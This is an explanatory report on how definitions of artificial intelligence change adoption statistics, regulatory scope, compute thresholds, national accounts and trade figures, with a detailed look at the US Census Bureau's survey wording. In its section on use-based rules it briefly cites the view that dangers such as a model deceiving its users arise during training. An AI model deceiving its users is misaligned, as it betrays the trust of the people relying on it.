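# How definitions of artificial intelligence change what is counted and who is regulated

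## What does it take to count or regulate "artificial intelligence"?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people associate with intelligence, such as recognising speech, playing chess or writing text. The name dates from 1955, when John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Computer scientists have never agreed on a single definition, but governments need one. Statistical offices count the firms that use AI, the money that goes into it and the patents that claim it. Legislatures write laws about AI, and companies need to know whether those laws cover their products. Each statistic or law depends on a scope rule, which is the wording, list, classifier or number that determines what it treats as AI.

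### One country, three adoption rates

An invented country has 1,000 firms. Forty train their own machine-learning models, which are programs that learn patterns from data instead of following steps a programmer wrote. Another 100 train no models but buy machine-learning software for production, for instance to spot faulty parts. Another 80 use AI only in the form of chatbots for office work. The other 780 use none of these.

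| A firm "uses AI" if it... | Firms counted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| trains models | 40 | 4% |
| trains models, or buys machine-learning software for production | 140 | 14% |
| does either of those, or uses a chatbot for office work | 220 | 22% |

All three rates are correct. Suppose the statistical office publishes 14% one year, adds chatbots to its questionnaire, and publishes 22% the next, though no firm has changed anything. Adoption seems to have grown by more than half. Statisticians call such a change in definition a series break, because figures from before and after it cannot be compared directly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, faced one in 2021, when new EU rules changed the definitions behind its labour force survey. It built corrected series so that users could follow the main indicators across the break. Differing definitions also make figures hard to compare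 between countries. A data reporting handbook from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists differing definitions, units and classifications among the major causes of real differences in data.

Suppose the same country passes a safety law for firms that run machine learning in production, and that all 40 firms with their own models do so. The law should then cover the 140 firms in the middle row. If the legislature borrows the narrowest rule, the law misses 100 of them, which is under-inclusion. If it borrows the widest, the law also covers 80 firms that use only office chatbots, which is over-inclusion. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Jonas Schuett, 2019) calls a definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that need no regulation given the law's objective, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that should be covered. Whether a definition of AI is too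 wide therefore depends on what the law is for.

### Drawing the line by what a system is or does

Scope rules define AI in six ways: by technique, similarity to human ability, function, use, input, and the company that builds it.

A rule based on technique lists methods, such as machine learning or, more narrowly, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Developers know which methods they used, so the list is easy to apply, and it can also serve as the basis for a survey question or a patent search. But a system's method is a poor guide to its risks. Schuett gives the example of game-playing programs, many of which use reinforcement learning but hardly any of which need regulating. Lists can also go out of date, since nobody knows whether today's methods will still be in use in twenty years. Drafters can make a list last longer by describing the methods broadly,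 but this makes the rule less precise.

The oldest approach defines AI by its likeness to human ability. The Dartmouth proposal, which the linguistics blog Language Log quotes in *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Marvin Minsky, one of its signatories, later defined the field as making machines do what would require intelligence in a person. Such definitions are easy to grasp and have outlived several generations of technology. They are also vague, because psychologists and philosophers dispute what human intelligence is, and a court cannot test for it in every case. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) found that AI researchers tend to define AI by ideal thinking or behaviour, while policy documents tend to define it by human thinking or behaviour.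 Human-based definitions best fit hypothetical future machines, so they may steer regulators away from systems already in use. Chatbots have weakened that objection, since much deployed software now does something recognisably human, but it still holds for a model that scores loan applications.

Defining AI by its function avoids comparing machines with people. Under the OECD's revised definition, a machine-based system counts as AI if it "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, content, a suggestion or a decision. Because the definition names no method, new methods do not make it obsolete, which suits a statistic that has to run for decades. But the definition is broad. It covers both a spam filter and the most powerful chatbot, and its scope depends heavily on the meaning of "infers", because an ordinary spreadsheet also turns inputs into outputs. The boundary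 is not obvious even to a specialist, because the OECD includes "knowledge-based approaches", an older family of programs that reason from stored facts and rules, alongside machine learning.

Other rules apply to particular uses of a system, such as facial recognition by the police or the screening of job applicants. Schuett rates this approach best at avoiding over-inclusion, because the harm a legislature wants to prevent often comes from a particular application. But new applications keep appearing, and a general-purpose model has no single use to write into a law. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss a Texas bill on automated decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. On their reading, an employer who asked a language model to help draft a job description might have had to write an impact assessment. They add that some dangers,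 such as a model that deceives its users, arise in training, before a rule about use would apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour regulating companies, so they read the bill as advocates, but it did define a "decision" broadly enough to allow their reading.

### Training compute and the companies that pay for it

A rule can also classify a system by what went into making it instead of by what it does. For the most advanced models, legislators have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers to fit a large body of data. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication.

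People often confuse this total with speed, which is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with a single chip. An Nvidia A100 can run at 312 trillion FLOP per second and a week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in a little over five weeks, and 1,000 chips would reach the same total in about a year. Specialists make this mistake too. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the training threshold in a Californian bill as operations "per second". Some rules do use speed. Executive Order 14110, which the US president issued in 2023, set one reporting threshold for a model's total training compute and a separate one for the capacity per second of computing clusters.

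Regulators use training compute as an easily measured proxy for the danger a model could pose. Proxies are common in law; a minimum voting age, for example, stands in for maturity. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Definitions built from nested proxies are especially prone to drift from their original purpose.

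Heim and Koessler defend the proxy on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outside party, such as the firm that rents out the chips, can verify it. The threshold is hard to dodge because, with a given method, less compute generally produces a weaker model. They concede that any fixed threshold will go out of date. More efficient methods let a model below the threshold do what once took far more compute, which is a reason to lower it. But as computing gets cheaper, smaller firms with unremarkable models also cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. They therefore want the threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, with tests of the model itself determining what the developer must do next.

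The case for regulating AI by training compute is strongest when scale drives capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a period when developers improved models mainly by enlarging pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and regulators could track chips and electricity to roughly predict how capable the models would be. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by computing for longer after the user asked a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that these operations fall outside training compute, so a rule based only on training compute does not count them.

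Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to define coverage by company. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than models do, so the figure should need fewer updates. The approach can cover risks that no feature of a model would reveal, such as the theft of a valuable training method. But it would miss a firm that built a dangerous model cheaply. The spending threshold depends on a definition of AI, and the sample wording refers to reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which brings back the vague comparison with human ability. The approach also doesn't help measure adoption, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten.

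A legislature can use more than one of the six, and Schuett recommends combining them. For example, a law could cover facial recognition for law enforcement that is based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). The use and the technique would each exclude cases that the other alone would wrongly cover. Schuett would not use the term "AI" to define the scope of laws at all.

### Why the boundary moves

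Even when a rule's wording stays fixed, the people who apply it may change their minds about what AI is. The best-known example is the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a task as AI once machines can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put this into words around 1970, in a remark usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, a page of adages and coinages, Tesler gives the original as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was describing people who think of intelligence as uniquely human and must therefore reclassify anything a machine or an animal turns out to do. The misquotation makes this a claim about the label "AI", which is what matters for a rule's scope.

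O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the idea that problems stop counting as AI once computers solve them to 1971, when Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with calling AI a collective name for problems that computers could not yet solve properly. The version most often repeated today, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", first appeared under McCarthy's name in 2011, after his death. O'Toole gives the example of early AI researchers who wrote programs to factorise polynomials and to integrate and differentiate expressions. They succeeded so well that colleagues moved the subject out of AI and into the design of algorithms. O'Toole suspects that this attitude may be obsolete, and chatbots support that view, since they work and people still call them AI.

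The effect causes problems where a rule leaves the person answering to judge what counts as AI. Schuett observes that a shift in what people generally consider AI does not by itself undermine a specific written definition. But such a shift can change the results of a survey that simply asks firms whether they "use AI". In the invented country, if 30 of the 100 firms with fault-spotting software now see it as ordinary factory equipment, the widest rate falls from 22% to 19%.

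Sellers widen the category by relabelling ordinary software as AI, or by claiming AI they do not have, a practice known as AI washing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2024) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with telling clients that they used AI in ways they did not, and the firms settled for $400,000 in total. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, which let McCarthy and colleagues present diverse problems to a funder under one name while keeping their distance from the rival field of cybernetics.

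*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) estimated how common AI washing is among 4,892 firms, using Chinese enforcement records as a check. The researchers flagged a firm in any quarter when it mentioned AI more than 75% of its industry did that year but its AI investment was in the bottom 25%. Experts then reviewed a sample. The resulting labels mark 10,972 firm-quarters (12.4%) as AI washing. China's securities regulator had confirmed violations in only 1,247 firm-quarters, so most of the labels depend on the researchers' own rule for what counts as "washing".

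The label also affects buyers. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which an "AI" label raised people's expectations of a familiar system whose workings had not changed, but did not improve their results with it. A manager who answers a survey based on a product's name will also mistake a new label for a change in the product. If 50 of the 780 non-users have accounting packages that the vendor has renamed "AI-powered", and are counted as users for that reason, the rate under the widest definition rises from 22% to 27%.

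### What a statistic needs and what a law needs

A statistical office can use a somewhat arbitrary rule as long as it keeps the rule the same. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2020) explain in *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys* that comparability over time is a key requirement of repeated official surveys, and often a reason to leave the method unchanged for as long as possible. The narrowest rule in the invented country, which counts only firms that train models, would show reliably over the years whether that activity was spreading. As the scope of the safety law, it would miss 100 of the 140 firms the legislature was trying to reach. A compute threshold that a regulator raises every year to keep pace with the newest models would have the opposite effect. The law would continue to reach the right developers, but an annual count of "covered models"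 would have a series break at every revision.

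## How many businesses use AI, and how much depends on the question asked?

The measured share of American businesses using AI rose from about 10% to about 17% between October and November 2025, mostly because the US Census Bureau changed a phrase in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the main source on AI use by US firms. The new wording created a series break, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

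### What the Census Bureau asked

From September 2023 the Bureau asked firms about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. On 17 November 2025 it kept the examples and the two-week window but replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its adverts should have answered no before that date and yes after it.

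*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that the Bureau chose the narrow phrase deliberately, first framing the question around production rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, adds that the question's designers chose conservative wording to capture significant use.

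Before the switch, the Bureau ran cognitive tests, in which interviewers ask people what they understand a draft question to mean. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) to the White House budget office records two rounds, which ended on 20 June 2025. They tested a supplement of extra AI questions that would run alongside the main survey for one twelve-week cycle. To make the concepts clearer, the final supplement split an old question about applications and technologies into one on techniques and one on functions. It also covered business functions other than production, and the core question was similarly broadened on the day the supplement went out. The request gives no test results, so it does not show how firms had understood "producing goods or services".

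The survey is large, but most of the businesses sampled don't answer it. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees each year and divides them into six panels of similar makeup. It surveys a different panel of about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. The sample excludes farms, railways and government bodies, and answering is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate during the supplement at around 10%, or about 117,000 replies. The Bureau weights replies to correct for differences in response by state, industry and size, but this doesn't remove the bias if firms keen on AI are more likely to reply than similar firms that are not.

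By Allen's count, about 10% to 11% of respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025. The Bureau keeps them in the denominator. Dropping them would raise an 18% rate to about 20%, so the treatment of unsure respondents is also a small part of the scope rule.

### Separating the wording from the growth

A federal shutdown complicates the comparison because the Bureau collected no data from 6 October to 16 November 2025 and resumed with the new question. The last round with the old wording began eight weeks before the first round with the new wording. The old rate had reached about 10%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The first rate under the new wording was 17.3%, according to a table of Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page kept by a health-care consultant. The increase of about 7 points may reflect both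 real growth and the change in wording.

The division depends on how fast use was growing during the gap. Allen finds that the old series rose 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts it at 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025, a slower average pace of roughly 3.1 points a year. The fastest plausible pace is 8.3 points a year, the rate at which the new series rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in the following 46 weeks.

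| Assumed pace of growth | Points a year | Growth over the eight weeks | Left for the wording | Share of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old series, average since September 2023 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 93% |
| Old series, year to September 2025 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 92% |
| New series, November 2025 to October 2026 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 83% |

A straight line is only an approximation. EIG, a US policy research group, noted that use began to rise more quickly at the start of 2025, while Allen saw the old series slow in the second quarter. Some evidence also suggests faster growth during the gap. The Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers the same questions every quarter, recorded its strongest growth in work use of generative AI in the quarter to November 2025. But the wording would account for less than half of the jump only if use among firms had grown faster than about 24 percentage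 points a year, six times the old series' latest pace.

The rate has risen considerably since then. The Census Bureau put it at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and Kent Applied's table gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Joining the old and new series on one chart would show a rise from 10% to 24.6% in about a year, but a little under half of that rise would come from the change in the questionnaire.

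The new question also changed which businesses appear to use AI. Allen reports that the rate rose across the break by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing. This implies an increase from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from under 5% to about 12% in manufacturing. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. Some factories may use AI in their sales offices but not on their production lines, and so report it only under the new question. Firms with fewer than five employees were among the heaviest users in the old series but fall clearly behind larger firms in the new one.

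### One firm, one vote

A rate of AI use is defined by how firms are weighted as well as by how the question is worded. The Bureau's headline rate is firm-weighted, so a two-person shop counts as much as a supermarket chain. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its staff, so it measures the share of jobs at firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the 2026 supplement, 18% of firms used AI, and the employment-weighted rate was 32%.

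Published figures by firm size show why the two rates differ so much. Allen gives the distribution of US firms and jobs by firm size. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's blog post, gives BTOS rates by firm size, averaged over the six surveys to early October 2026. For firms with fewer than 50 employees, the table uses the simple average of Willison's four smaller size classes.

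| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by share of firms gives an overall rate of about 23%, and weighting it by share of jobs gives about 34%. The first figure almost entirely reflects small businesses, which are 95% of firms, and the second mostly reflects the largest 1%.

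The supplement also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks. They did at 23% of firms (41% weighted by employment), more than the 18% that reported using AI in a business function. Evidently, some firms do not count themselves as AI users even though their staff use it. Rates of 18%, 23%, 32% and 41% can therefore all be drawn from the same firms' answers to one questionnaire.

### Other surveys of the same period

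Allen compares BTOS with two other surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers whether they use generative AI for their job. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior executives which of seven AI technologies their firm uses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds two commercial sources, a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey and an index from Ramp, a US company-card provider. The index counts a firm as a user if Ramp's records show it paying for an AI product that month.

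| Source | Date | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS supplement | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | Firm used AI in any function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms; 32% by employment |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Nov 2025 | Worker uses generative AI for the job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Nov 2025 | Firm uses at least one of seven technologies | 69% of the sample; 78% by employment |
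| McKinsey | May – June 2026 | Respondent's organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Ramp | Sept 2026 | Firm paid for an AI product during the month | 55.9% of the sample |

Among figures from roughly the same month, the widest gap is between BTOS, at 18%, and the executives' survey, at 78%. Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis explain most of the variation, because the executives' survey weights by employment and draws far more large firms. The Bureau's supplement, published after Allen's note of early April 2026, makes that explanation look incomplete. Weighting BTOS by employment raises its figure to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points. No reweighting of BTOS could close the rest, because only about 41% of even its largest firms used AI by October 2026.

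Most of the gap must therefore come from the question and from who answers it, both of which Allen discusses as secondary causes. The executives saw a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing by machine learning, and people shown a list remember systems they would not otherwise have called AI. BTOS respondents may still take the question to mean substantial use. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, or feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure. The executives' survey had only 1,032 responses, but *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate, 69% of firms, in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia.

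The 41% figure is a share of workers rather than businesses, and it depends heavily on the reference period. About 35% of workers had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, and only 12% had used it daily. The overall rate has not risen steadily. It was 33% in August 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), and Allen's figures imply about 31% that November, before it rose to 41% a year later.

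Ramp's records track payments, so they don't depend on what respondents think AI is. But they miss free tools, count a firm that has just one subscription, and cover only Ramp's customers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, presents the result as more than half of "all businesses", although the Census rate for the same month was about 24%. McKinsey's figure is even less like a count of firms, because 36% of its 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion and McKinsey weights countries by their share of world output.

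AI adoption figures from different surveys can easily mislead when compared over time. The Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey reached 850,000 firms and asked about five technologies: guided vehicles, machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing and voice recognition. McElheran, in *AI Adoption in America*, found that fewer than 6% of firms used any of them, or just over 18% weighted by employment. When BTOS began in 2023, it put AI use at 3.7% of firms. AI use presumably did not fall in the years around ChatGPT's release, but the questions differed. BTOS asked about "AI" by name over a two-week period, while the older survey named each technology. Comparing the 18% from 2018 with the 18% from late 2025 would also wrongly suggest that nothing had changed, because the first is weighted by employment and the second by firm.

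### What survives a comparison with Europe

The European counterpart to BTOS, coordinated by Eurostat, surveys firms in 32 countries about their use of information technology. It lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition, image recognition and natural language generation, and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of them for any purpose. It excludes firms with fewer than ten employees.

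Until 2025, firm surveys showed higher AI use in Europe than in the US, even though US workers reported using AI on the job more than European workers did. Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed traced this reversal to the US survey's wording about production. Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production processes. More use it for marketing and sales (35%), organising business processes (31%) and accounting (23%). When only production use is compared, the US led in early 2025, with 7% of firms against an EU average of about 4%.

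The economists then projected US use from European data. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was on average five times the share using it in production. If the same ratio held in the US, the 7% of firms using AI in production would imply 34% using it for any purpose. When the Census Bureau asked its new question a few months later, the share was 17%. By October the share measured with the old question had risen to 10%, and a projection from that figure would have been 45%, even further off.

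The St. Louis Fed economists suspect that the single American question, with its few examples, still misses use that Europe's list picks up. The Bureau's supplements support this, since questions closer to the European ones found higher rates. Excluding the smallest firms from BTOS makes little difference, so the size cut-off does not explain the gap. American firms may also have read "producing goods or services" broadly, since a law firm that drafts contracts with a chatbot, for example, is producing a service. The old American rate was more than half of the new one, whereas in Europe production use is about a fifth of all use. If American firms did read the question broadly, the European multiple was the wrong one to apply, and the evidence does not support the claim that the gap between firm and worker surveys was "mostly illusory".

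Rankings of AI use within Europe are fairly reliable, because the countries share a questionnaire and those that score high on production use tend to score high on any use. An American lead over Europe in production use is also plausible, since worker surveys point the same way, but the estimate of its size is unreliable. Comparisons of overall use are much weaker. By the ratios above, about a fifth of EU firms used AI for some purpose, close to the 17% BTOS measured in late 2025, but the EU figure comes from a list of eight technologies and the BTOS figure from a single general question. Surveys that use one questionnaire in several countries, as Yotzov and colleagues did, avoid this problem, but their samples are far smaller than those of the official surveys.

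Adding a ninth technology to a survey's list can raise the rate of AI use but not lower it, because a firm needs only one match to count. If the statistical office records the answer for each item, it can also calculate the rate for the original eight and publish both. It cannot do this when it rewords a single question.

### A third wording in eleven months

The BTOS question changed again in October 2026 because of the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name*. Willison reports that from 19 October the Bureau asked about use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The Bureau also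 replaced the examples, which had mostly been techniques, with uses such as data analysis, marketing, customer service and pricing.

Successive rounds of BTOS question different firms, so the best check on the new wording is to compare each panel with its own answers twelve weeks earlier, when the question still said "AI". In Kent Applied's table, reported AI use rose 2.4 points, from 21.8% to 24.2%, in the first panel to see the new term, and 2.6 points, from 22.4% to 25.0%, in the second. In the six rounds before the change, the twelve-week rise ranged from 1.8 to 3.2 points. The new term has so far caused no visible break in the headline rate, though the clearer examples may have raised the rate while the unfamiliar name lowered it.

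The change may also have confused some respondents. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% answered "do not know" after the change, up from 10% to 11% in late 2025. It also notes that nobody has established a link to the new name.

### Should the old question run beside the new one?

The case for replacing the old question is strong. It left out marketing, administration and finance, where firms were using AI most, and the St. Louis Fed economists describe early papers that took the resulting low rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly. A consistent series is of limited use to anyone deciding policy now if it measures the wrong thing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) lists data consistency among the criteria for choosing questions, along with question performance,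 cognitive test results and user feedback, and the old wording was doing worse on those other three.

The Bureau could have run both versions for a while, giving each to a random part of the sample, a practice known as a parallel run. The difference between the two groups would then have measured the effect of the wording directly, without assuming a growth rate for the gap.

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) was well suited to a split test, in which each half of a panel gets a different version of the question. Half a panel is about 100,000 businesses, which at a 10% response rate gives about 10,000 replies. If the replies behaved like a simple random sample, the standard error on a 10% rate would be about 0.3 points, and a seven-point difference between versions would have been obvious in the first two weeks. After a full twelve-week cycle, with about 60,000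 replies to each version, the Bureau could also have estimated the effect of the wording by firm size and for larger industries.

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data, which Willison reproduces, showing AI use among firms with 250 or more employees falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Further rounds with the same question would have shown whether the decline was real or noise, but the shutdown interrupted the series and the new wording ended it. By February 2026 about 30% of firms of that size reported using AI "in any of its business functions". Because the question had changed, that figure can't show whether the summer decline was real.

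Running the old and new questions in parallel gives each version half the replies. This hurts most in small states and industries, where sampling error is already a problem. EIG puts the standard error for a whole sector at one to three points. Asking every firm both questions would keep the full sample, but it would lengthen the form, and a firm's answer to the first question would affect its answer to the second. One cycle with both questions would have been enough to link the two series. There is little reason to run the old question indefinitely, because its meaning also changes over time. As chatbots become part of how firms produce services, more chatbot use fits wording that once excluded it.

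The October 2026 change needed the same test, but the test was harder to arrange because an agency ordered to stop using the old term can hardly keep printing it on half its questionnaires.

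## How do national accounts, trade figures and industry totals mark off AI?

Surveys like the Census Bureau's count the firms that use AI, while figures for whole economies measure money. The classifications behind those figures have only begun to include categories for AI, so anyone who quotes an AI total for a country's output, trade or industry has had to choose which existing categories to add up.

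### AI as a kind of software

Statistical offices calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, using a common rulebook called the System of National Accounts (SNA). The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the newest edition, *System of National Accounts 2025*, on 10 June 2025. The 2008 edition did not mention AI.

The UN's *Chapter 22*, a draft of the new chapter on digitalisation, defines AI as the capabilities of a computer program, or of a system it controls, that emulate human recognition, reasoning and communication, along with prediction. Like other definitions based on human ability, it is vague. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the National Accounts* (Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts, 2022) records that when the drafters consulted countries on an earlier wording, Germany replied that it would include systems that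 were clearly not AI.

National accounts treat AI as a special type of software. The asset list in the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Background document to the report of the Intersecretariat Working Group* (2024) has a class for computer software "including artificial intelligence systems". Beneath it, an "of which" line shows AI as part of the software total without adding to it. AI programs already belonged to the software class, so naming them does not change GDP. The new treatment of data as an asset can raise GDP, but data have a separate class.

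The line leaves out most of what people mean by AI spending. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts explained its choices in a guidance note, *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*. It accepted there was a case for counting hardware as well as software, but kept to software for practical reasons, so the whole price of a self-driving tractor counts as equipment. The group also excluded the cost of training data, because counting it under both AI and data would inflate the total. The draft chapter allows an exception for data that a developer assembles solely to build one program and cannot reuse.

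Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a new model that it will run itself.

| Spending | $ million | Where the 2025 SNA puts it | In the AI line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 500 | ICT equipment | No |
| Data-centre building | 250 | Buildings and structures | No |
| Reusable training data | 100 | Data and databases | No |
| Engineers' work on the model | 150 | Computer software, including AI | Yes |

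The AI line would show $150 million plus the wear on the chips during training, which is a cost of making the model. A newspaper would probably report $1 billion. The recorded value of identical models would also differ depending on whether the developer sold or kept them. The price of a model sold outright would normally recover the cost of the data, so the recorded value would include it, whereas a model the developer kept would be recorded at its cost of production without the data.

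The line also leaves out much everyday use of AI, because it records only AI that a firm owns or licenses for the long term. A firm that pays monthly for a chatbot, with no long contract, is buying a service, so it could count as an AI user in every survey and still have no AI in its capital stock.

### Who has published the split?

No statistical office appears to have published the AI line yet. The working group's background document points out that nobody can enforce SNA recommendations, and the draft chapter only encourages countries to report AI separately. In the 2022 consultation, 38 of 48 respondents supported naming AI in the asset classes, but six of the ten EU members that replied were against it. Most objections were practical, since firms' accounts rarely separate AI from other software. Romania warned that firms might misunderstand the categories and report the same spending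 twice.

In a later consultation on the draft chapter itself, respondents asked how a line for AI assets would help anyone study labour markets, one of the draft's stated reasons for including it. According to the UN's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the drafters proposed to rewrite the passage.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles US GDP, and its paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* confirms that no line in the US accounts identifies AI. The bureau's director, Arora (2026), promised in June to release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year. A BEA page updated after the White House's September order on terminology still lists the release as planned, but now refers to the "SI economy". Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has so far only described a method,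 in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

The forthcoming American statistics will have a different scope from the SNA line. Arora's description of AI production includes data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use, and only algorithm development falls within the software class. The statistics are modelled on BEA's satellite accounts, which regroup figures from the main accounts by theme. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) report that, by this method, the digital economy made up 10.0% of US GDP in 2022 and the marine economy 1.8%. Themes can overlap, so an AI share could not simply be added to the digital economy's 10.0%. A country that published both an SNA line and a satellite account for AI would have two official AI totals, which might differ several-fold.

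### Substitutes for the missing line

In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) build their own total by treating American AI as a single sector. They arrive at about $250 billion for 2025, under 1% of US GDP, but estimate that the sector's quality-adjusted output grew by roughly 2,600% a year. Output can grow this fast in so small a sector because quality adjustment counts cheaper and better computation as extra output, even when customers spend little more. They identify improvements in algorithms as the largest driver, so the growth rate depends heavily on how one prices those improvements.

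*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) tracks the investment boom through data-centre buildings and the chips and other equipment inside them, all of which the SNA line omits. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) uses wider categories, comparing all investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. In the third quarter of 2026, their contributions to GDP growth were about equal in size and roughly cancelled out, because GDP excludes imports. This investment category is too wide to measure AI because it includes office laptops and payroll software, and too narrow because it leaves out the construction of data centres.

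The OECD working paper *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* takes a third approach, which is to scale down existing totals. It multiplies spending from the national accounts by an "AI intensity", a share derived from patents, university programmes and workforce data. If 4% of an industry's relevant activity concerned AI, for instance, 4% of its spending would count as AI investment. The method uses data that countries already publish, but it assumes that spending is proportional to patents and staff. That is doubtful for the newest models, where a small team can use a very large amount of computing.

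### What the WTO counts as an AI-enabling good

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses customs codes to identify goods that enable AI. Its *AI-Enabling Products* (2025) matches a list of goods to codes in the Harmonized System, using the first six digits, which are the same worldwide. The list comes from an annex to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, which labels it "non-exhaustive". It ranges from raw materials to semiconductors and other intermediate inputs. Trade in these goods came to $2.3 trillion in 2023, according to the report's summary as reposted by WITA, a Washington trade association.

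Much of that trade has nothing to do with AI. Customs codes describe products, not how they are used. Code 8542.31, for processors and controllers, covers the chips in washing machines and cars as well as those used to train language models. Code 8471.50 covers processing units, whether a company uses them for AI or for its accounts. The raw materials have even wider uses. High-purity silicon, for example, also goes into solar panels.

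The trade data don't separate out AI's share, but company accounts give a sense of scale. Nvidia, which dominated the market for AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $47.5 billion for the year to January 2024, about 2% of the WTO's $2.3 trillion total for "AI-enabling" goods in 2023. This comparison understates AI's part, because it leaves out rival chips and most of the equipment around them, and because a component can cross several borders and be counted each time. Even so, AI probably made up only a small part of the total. "AI-enabling" is an accurate name if it means goods that AI needs, but a headline that calls the total "AI trade" is wrong.

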